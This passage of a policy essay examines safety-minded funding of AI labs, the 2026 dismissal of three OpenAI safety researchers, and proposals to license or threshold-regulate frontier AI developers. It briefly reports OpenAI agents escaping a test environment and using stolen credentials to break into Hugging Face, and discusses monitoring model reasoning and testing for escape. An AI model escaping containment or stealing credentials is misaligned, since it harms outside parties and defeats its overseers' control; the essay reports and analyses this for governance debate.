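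Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. But it was only 3% of the $1 billion that Musk had wanted to announce as OpenAI's starting commitment. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a respected safety funder.

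A defender of the grant, replying in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, denies that it helped create OpenAI, saying that Altman didn't need the money and invited Open Philanthropy to join in. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the grant for OpenAI's models. But it strengthens Hoffman's objection, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, most of what it received was endorsement.

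According to the same reply, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, though it is difficult to show what any one director changed. His formal position was strong. When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI listed a board of four people, so Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat, had a quarter of the votes.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife had co-founded Anthropic. Two years later, a different set of directors fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within days, and new directors replaced the board that had ousted him. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make the employees, or the investors whose money OpenAI needed, accept the decision. A funder who buys a board seat to stop a lab in an emergency should expect the same problem.

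### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic with at least nine other OpenAI employees. Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the second round.

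Anthropic said it would use its first funding round for research that needed a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. Some of the problems its founders wanted to study appear only in large models, so a lab without such models can't study them directly. The company has since also argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

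Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a careful lab might also feel that it has to be a strong one. Suppose one team takes full precautions, its only rival takes none, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Full precautions cost the careful team one point, so it wins only if it is more than one point more capable than its rival. For *µ* of at least 1, the chance of that is:

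(*µ* − 1)² / (2*µ*²)

The careful team's chance of winning is zero at *µ* = 1, one in eight at *µ* = 2 and about 40% at *µ* = 10. In a close race it nearly always loses, and its care has no effect on the AI that wins. It can improve its chances by raising more money and hiring better researchers, as Anthropic did, but a stronger competitor gives its rivals more reason to cut corners.

Anthropic's founders had already worked on both AI safety and making AI more capable. The company's list of its team's earlier research includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and studies of how to interpret neural networks, but also GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI famous, and the scaling laws that encouraged developers to train ever larger models. It also includes learning from human preferences, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers worked on this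 method as a way to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots, so a lab's sincere safety research can also speed up its own products.

### More labs, and a faster race

Backing safety-minded labs made capability less concentrated, at least as measured by the number of developers. In 2015 OpenAI's founders feared that Google would win alone. In 2026 Google shares the frontier with two companies founded by people worried about safety. Other rivals might have emerged without them, and in 2015 Musk was already comparing OpenAI's budget with Facebook's as well as Google's. But a different challenger would have had to find the researchers OpenAI recruited, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for at least part of the increase in frontier developers.

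The number of frontier labs understates how concentrated market share and political influence are, because the labs are not fully independent. They need enormous amounts of computing power, and new labs have mostly obtained it from older technology firms. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide OpenAI with $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would advise Microsoft on what to offer its cloud customers. Microsoft later became OpenAI's main backer, and Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic.

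The race models imply that dispersing capability in this way made AI less safe. But the labs in Gan's model are identical, whereas Anthropic's backers were betting that theirs would behave differently. To make up for the extra competition, a careful lab would have to reduce the danger from its rivals too, for example by publishing safety methods that they adopt.

OpenAI very likely sped up the race. It competed with DeepMind for staff from the start, and ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, set off a rush of investment and rival products. Karnofsky has acknowledged that, all else being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But nobody knows by how many months OpenAI sped up progress, since others were also improving the methods and chips. The 2017 grant can have contributed very little to this, because it was such a small part of OpenAI's funding.

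The labs also drew in people who would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere. Figures on where safety researchers work are incomplete, but two of the largest safety teams in 2022 were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Anthropic had around 40 employees in all roles that spring. Of three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, for example, Mikita Balesni had come from Apollo Research, a safety organisation he helped to start, Jasmine Wang from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where she led a team, and Tomek Korbak from Anthropic. Balesni's and Wang's moves each took an experienced person away from an organisation that could check on the labs from outside. Employing respected safety researchers also makes a company more convincing when it tells officials that it can be trusted.

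### What insiders have achieved

Insiders can point to results. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At OpenAI, Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Before joining OpenAI, Wang, Korbak and Balesni started a position paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. People from across the industry contributed. Developers who can read this reasoning may catch a model planning to misbehave, but according to the paper, some ways of building models could make such monitoring impossible.

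OpenAI also let outsiders examine one of its worst failures. In July 2026 it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and an outside evaluator can hardly investigate such an incident without someone like him inside the company.

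Companies can undo most of these achievements. The labs wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, as Anthropic has done more than once. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and critics say the team never received its share.

Some safety researchers who favour working at labs think that whether a safety measure delays releases matters more than how many resources it uses. A company may give up 5% of its computing power to safety with little complaint, because the work runs alongside everything else, but fight a review that delays a release by a few weeks. On this view, insiders can get a lot done if they ask for money and computers and avoid causing delays. Sceptics reply that safety staff who never delay a release mainly improve the company's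 image. Both could be right, since research on how to read a model's reasoning is valuable even if it delays nothing, but it can't substitute for the ability to stop a dangerous model.

A more sweeping criticism is that labs drop any safety measure as soon as it threatens their growth. This is hard to refute, because a critic can describe almost any decision that hurts a lab's business as good publicity. The usual counterexample is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, in which the company risked losing the partnership by resisting looser terms for military use of its models. The failed dismissal of Altman also counts against the criticism, because OpenAI's directors acted against the company's commercial interest.

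### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later it told Fortune magazine that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't say what the violations were. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

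The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI's public explanation did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

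Wang said that the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the executive had shared the account with her for recruiting, and that she later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's new Astra model, which reportedly made monitoring harder, and say the leak damaged their own work on that problem.

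The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have broken an OpenAI rule while doing work his managers had approved, especially since he and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding the specifics, but without them outsiders can't check its account or tell whether he broke a clear rule, an unclear one or none.

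Even if OpenAI is telling the truth, the dispute shows how much an insider's influence depends on the employer. The company sets the rules on sharing information, judges whether someone has broken them, and can remove that person from the building the same day. The researchers fear that colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow will stop talking to outside evaluators. A real security breach would justify some dismissals, but a lab that wants its staff to work with outsiders would also need to tell staff clearly what they may share.

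### Whether to take the job

The career-advice group 80,000 Hours treats jobs at frontier AI companies as an important option for people who want to reduce AI risk, but warns that a particular role's effects are hard to assess and that some roles could do substantial harm. The main argument for taking these jobs is access to the newest models, large budgets and the staff who decide what to release. If careful people refuse to work at the labs, the labs will hire others. A campaign to shame people out of such jobs would also do the most damage to the labs most responsive to criticism, and might let a company that cares less about safety take the lead.

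Opponents answer that helping an industry's leading firms grow doesn't usually reduce the harm the industry does. Salaries, shares and friendships make it harder for employees to conclude that their company should slow down, and they may gradually start to justify whatever it does. Some researchers who defend lab jobs accept part of this. They advise people who are easily swayed by colleagues not to take these jobs, but insist that employees can openly disagree with the company without leaving.

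The argument that somebody else would take the job is strongest for ordinary engineering posts, where the labs have many good applicants. But if a similar applicant would otherwise fill the post, a careful person can do only limited good by taking it, unless being careful changes how they do the work. In specialised safety jobs, a good candidate may be much better than the next one, so taking the job can make more difference. It also takes more away from outside scrutiny if that candidate would otherwise be evaluating the labs independently.

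Whether someone should join a safety-minded lab depends on the job. Someone who will investigate incidents, publish the results and have a say over releases has a much better case for joining than someone who will make models faster and hopes to gain influence later. Before accepting, candidates can ask who can block a release, what they may publish, and how they may talk to outside evaluators. They can also save enough money to be able to resign.

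## Proposals to license frontier developers

Safety staff inside a lab can argue against a release, but the company decides. Licensing would move that decision to a government. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI developers to hold a licence, so licensing has not yet changed how concentrated US frontier development is. Its effect on concentration would depend heavily on its design.

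### How a licence would work

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early account of licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Licensing rules have to define which models need a licence, so that a university training a small model doesn't have to apply. Anderljung and colleagues mention one simple option, a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training. A developer knows before training starts whether a planned model will exceed the threshold, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford compliance too.

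A developer applying for permission to train a model might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of the planned training run. For permission to release the model, it would also need test results. The developer and outside experts would check whether the finished model could, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

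Anderljung and colleagues sketch how the results could determine whether and how a developer releases a model. A model that almost certainly poses no severe risk needs no special restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer might release the model but watch it closely for a year. A model with some dangerous uses needs safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If the developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it doesn't release the model.

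A developer keeps its licence only as long as it meets the standards. Users discover abilities that testers missed, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. If a model is riskier than expected, the regulator could demand more safeguards or revoke the licence, as financial regulators can revoke a bank's.

Revoking a licence works well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it does very little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers not release models openly until doing so appears safe enough. A licensing system that relies on revocation therefore favours companies that keep their models closed, even if the law never mentions open weights.

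Many proposals that people call licensing are compulsory tests, after which a developer can go ahead unless the government vetoes it. Under a licence, the developer has to wait until the regulator approves. The tests may be identical, but an understaffed regulator delays every developer if they need a licence and lets nearly all of them through if it only has a veto.

### What a small entrant would pay

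Some costs of a licence rise with the size of the developer, while others are about the same for everyone. Any applicant would need a security team, specialists in biological and cyber risks, lawyers and record-keepers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these fixed costs come to $40 million a year, and that testing costs another 1% of a developer's annual budget:

| Annual budget | Fixed costs | Testing | Total | Share of budget |
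|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $40 million | $2 million | $42 million | 21% |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $60 million | 3% |
| $10 billion | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million | 1.4% |

The licence could easily stop the smallest company from building a frontier model, though if Konwinski is right that a new one costs billions of dollars, that company wouldn't have built one anyway. A realistic challenger would pay 3% and the leader 1.4%, which is unfair but probably won't decide who competes. These costs would do the most harm if the threshold for needing a licence were low enough to include companies well behind the frontier.

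Waiting for approval may be a bigger problem than the cost of the licence. If approval takes three months, the smallest company spends $50 million before it can sell anything, which is more than its licence costs in a year. The largest company also has to wait, but it can sell older models in the meantime and has learned from earlier applications what the regulator wants. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller organisations. A subsidy covering half the fixed costs would cut the smallest company's burden from 21% of its budget to 11%, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

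### From Altman's testimony to the Sanders bill

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. But he asked the senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source work. IBM's witness at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, disagreed with him and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

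Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out two months after the 2023 hearing. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research arm. Another had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Not every author endorsed every claim.

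Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about licensing, even though many of them came from industry. They presented it as one option, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator that can fine developers. They thought licensing would be excessive for the systems of 2023, and justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They also warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that officials who relied on industry expertise might come to favour the industry.

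In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures but don't require them to ask permission. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had changed this because its skill at finding software flaws showed that the risks had arrived.

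Amodei wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it. His proposal is closer to testing with a veto than to licensing, because the government has to act to stop a release. He says tougher measures may follow if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

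Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 3 September 2026. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, according to his office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

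Sanders's bill begins with a moratorium, and the new agency's rules would determine whether the review that follows amounts to a licence. Nobody could get permission to build superintelligence, so no company could gain a licensed monopoly on it. But the bill defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, so the agency might first have to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal.

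### The bills before Congress

Other members of Congress have proposed less drastic rules. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who don't comply, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

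By December there were three more detailed bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, because advanced models would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members from both parties outlined in November, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could then block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards.

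| Proposal | What happens before release | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | An agency licenses efforts above a capability threshold | Licence |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | A regulator approves release and perhaps training | Licence, as one option |
| Amodei, 2026 | Third parties test the model and the government can block it | Test with a veto |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Development stops until an agency can review models | Ban and moratorium |
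| MONITOR Act, 2026 | The government approves each advanced model | Licence |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Government staff test the model and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Test with a veto |
| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Private verifiers assess the developer and the government can block the model | Test with a veto |

Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, so a developer that failed the tests would be in much the same position as one without a licence. The difference between standards and licensing matters most when the government is slow or undecided. Hashim and colleagues say that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which they consider very long given the pace of AI, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once.

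### What the federal government requires now

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

President Trump's main order on the subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), relies on cooperation and opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the testing provisions authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Any compulsory rule would have to come from Congress.

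The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has agreements with major developers to test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the order to build on that work. A developer can legally decline to take part.

The government has nevertheless stopped companies from selling models. In June 2026, the month of the order, Anthropic had to withdraw its latest models temporarily after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential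 regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the White House commitment of September 2026, the labs agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and six companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The commitment is a promise, and the auditors hired under it have no power to withhold permission. California, New York and Illinois have laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits that create legal duties, but none of the three requires a licence.

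Licensing is fairly compared with the current informal system, in which officials can stop a release under laws meant for something else and then negotiate with the company. Large developers have lawyers, lobbyists and the president's attention, while a small one may not know whom to call. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If the Act also required officials to publish their criteria and apply them to every developer, it could be fairer to entrants than the current system.

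### Howard's objection

The best-known criticism of *Frontier AI Regulation* came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, who had given feedback on the paper. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power so severely that it might destroy the society it was supposed to protect.

Howard argues that these models are general-purpose tools, so nobody can guarantee that they won't cause harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. People inside the licensed companies will still have the full model, which they can alter, study and use to build a better one. Everyone else will have a strong reason to steal it, or to get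 a job where they can control it. Howard adds that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He is right that tests can't prove a general-purpose model harmless. Drug trials can't prove that a medicine is harmless either, but they keep some dangerous ones off the market. Licensing can be worthwhile without guaranteeing safety, but only if it stops enough dangerous models to justify the power it creates.

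Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep the weights of the strongest models private, though no law requires it, so a licence would mainly affect developers who want to publish their weights. That effect is smaller than the one Howard describes, but those developers do the most to spread capability.

Howard would regulate how AI is used, through liability for people who do harm with it, safety checks and disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment such as DNA printers. He writes that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim looks much weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face started from one of OpenAI's test environments, where a rule on public release wouldn't have applied to them. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023, arguing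 that companies use models internally, and thieves can steal them, before any release. A defender of Howard could answer that OpenAI was using the agents at the time, so a rule on use could still apply. But that rule would have to cover what happens inside the lab, which is much of what a development licence does.

### Whether licensing is workable

Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They argued that the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, so a government can't limit that capability to a few developers for long. Meanwhile, they said, licensing would concentrate the industry further, and if everyone builds on the same few models, one flaw can affect everyone.

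The cost of reaching the frontier has risen. In 2023, Howard estimated that training a powerful model cost about $100 million, while Konwinski now estimates billions. Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right, because a capability that costs billions this year may be cheap a few years later.

If better methods halve the computation needed for a particular dangerous capability every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that just catches it today would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP within three years to keep catching it. Leaving the threshold unchanged would delay the spread of the capability but not prevent it, while repeatedly lowering it would bring in more and more small developers, on whom the fixed costs of licensing fall hardest. It is therefore hard to see how licensing could stay limited to a few developers and also keep working over time. Anderljung and colleagues largely accept this,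 writing that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and protect against dangerous uses.

The few years in between could still be useful if governments spent them strengthening defences. That is a case for a temporary licensing requirement, and a law could include an expiry date.

Neel Guha and co-authors, most of them at Stanford, asked in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) whether governments could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found technical and institutional obstacles to all four. Licensing, for example, requires an agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough and an agency with staff who can apply it. They also warned that regulatory aims can conflict, as when a safety rule makes it harder for new companies to compete. They didn't reject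 regulation altogether, but they wanted lawmakers to identify the harm first and then check that the proposed rule would address it.

### Private evaluators and protection against favouritism

Because good tests are lacking, some supporters of regulation propose licensing the testers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would have the government license and oversee independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The very largest developers, roughly five companies, would each have to retain one. The reason for using private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to do the work, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that the tests don't exist yet. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also favours the bill because it doesn't fix technical standards in law.

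Amodei would accept either a government agency or authorised private evaluators, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets". Competing evaluators may invent better tests, but if developers choose and pay them, they may also compete to be lenient. The government can withdraw a bad evaluator's licence only if it has staff who can recognise a bad evaluator, so private testing still requires public expertise. A regulator could also assign evaluators to developers, which would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to please them.

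In the summer of 2026 Hassabis proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal law and answers to a government agency. An AI body without a federal law to enforce or an agency overseeing it would leave the leading companies largely in charge of their own rules.

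A narrow scope protects small developers more reliably. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. But if Amodei's threshold stays high, the direct costs fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The accusation would be stronger if the leading labs helped define the tests, since they could choose ones that suit their own methods.

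Limiting the government's veto to the four risks is meant to stop officials from blocking a model for its politics. Amodei also asks for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal would help, and under a licence the deadline matters most to a company with no other products. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the licence would become a veto, and an understaffed regulator might let a dangerous model through. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, if a verifier finds a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general can ask a court to block it, and a judge makes the final decision. That makes it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company or spare a friendly one, but a court may take weeks to stop a release that does its damage in days.

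## Compute and revenue thresholds in law

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers of the most powerful models, but don't require them to have a licence. All four use a compute threshold to identify these developers, and the American laws add a revenue test. These tests determine whether a small competitor has the same duties as Google or hardly any.

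### Counting the computation

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute. The size is the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

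Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but well under California's 10²⁶. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed California's threshold.

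Unlike dense models, many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. It rivalled the leading American chatbots of its day, so a developer could come close to the frontier while staying below both thresholds.

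The formula covers only the main training run. The three state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improve a model after that run. A developer who uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has used a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the states' threshold. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so a regulator would need their records to be sure of the total.

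### The five laws

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because of concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

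After the veto, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use almost the same definitions.

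| Law | Models covered | Revenue test | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption of risk | None | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | None | Safety protocol, ability to shut models down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed |
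| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | Similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration, a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
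| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | Similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration, yearly independent audit | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The state laws have two tiers. A company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but earns less than $500 million a year is in the lower tier. California requires it to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write a framework, and SB 53's million-dollar fines apply only to large developers.

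In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models and shouldn't be classed with them, as the think tank Center for Data Innovation explains in its commentary *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, according to the think tank Third Way. This lets officials correct mistakes in both directions but gives them more discretion over individual companies than the states' automatic rules do.

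New York's law comes closest to licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and no official has to decide whether the model is safe, so filing it is more like registering a business than asking permission.

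The state laws have effects beyond their own states because developers rarely build a separate model for each one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Congress could still replace them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

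### Protecting the leaders or burdening them

Critics say that thresholds protect incumbents by adding costs that challengers can't afford, while supporters say that thresholds burden only incumbents because smaller developers are exempt.

The supporters are mostly right about the direct costs of the state laws. A challenger can develop a frontier model, start selling it and bring in $500 million of revenue in a year before it has to write a safety framework. If it needed a licence, it would have to pay before it could sell anything.

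Few public figures exist for the cost of compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that frameworks, audits and reports cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden is a hundred times larger, but 1% is unlikely to drive it out of the market.

The leaders' extra costs may be smaller than this, because they were already doing much of the work. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that required transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He also argues that it holds developers to their safety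 commitments. A newcomer whose revenue passes the threshold would have to produce a kind of document that its rivals designed, but it could write its own framework rather than copy theirs.

The critics have a better case in Europe. The EU's duties for powerful models have no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has much the same duties as Google. The maximum fine is also harsher for small companies, because it is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, but 15% of turnover for a company with €100 million. Regulators can impose less than the maximum, but a small company's investors still have to consider it. The EU would least want to hold back European challengers such as the French company Mistral, which Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, include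 among the newcomers training models at the frontier.

The threshold also affects developers of open-source models. The EU exempts them from some of its paperwork unless their model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models.

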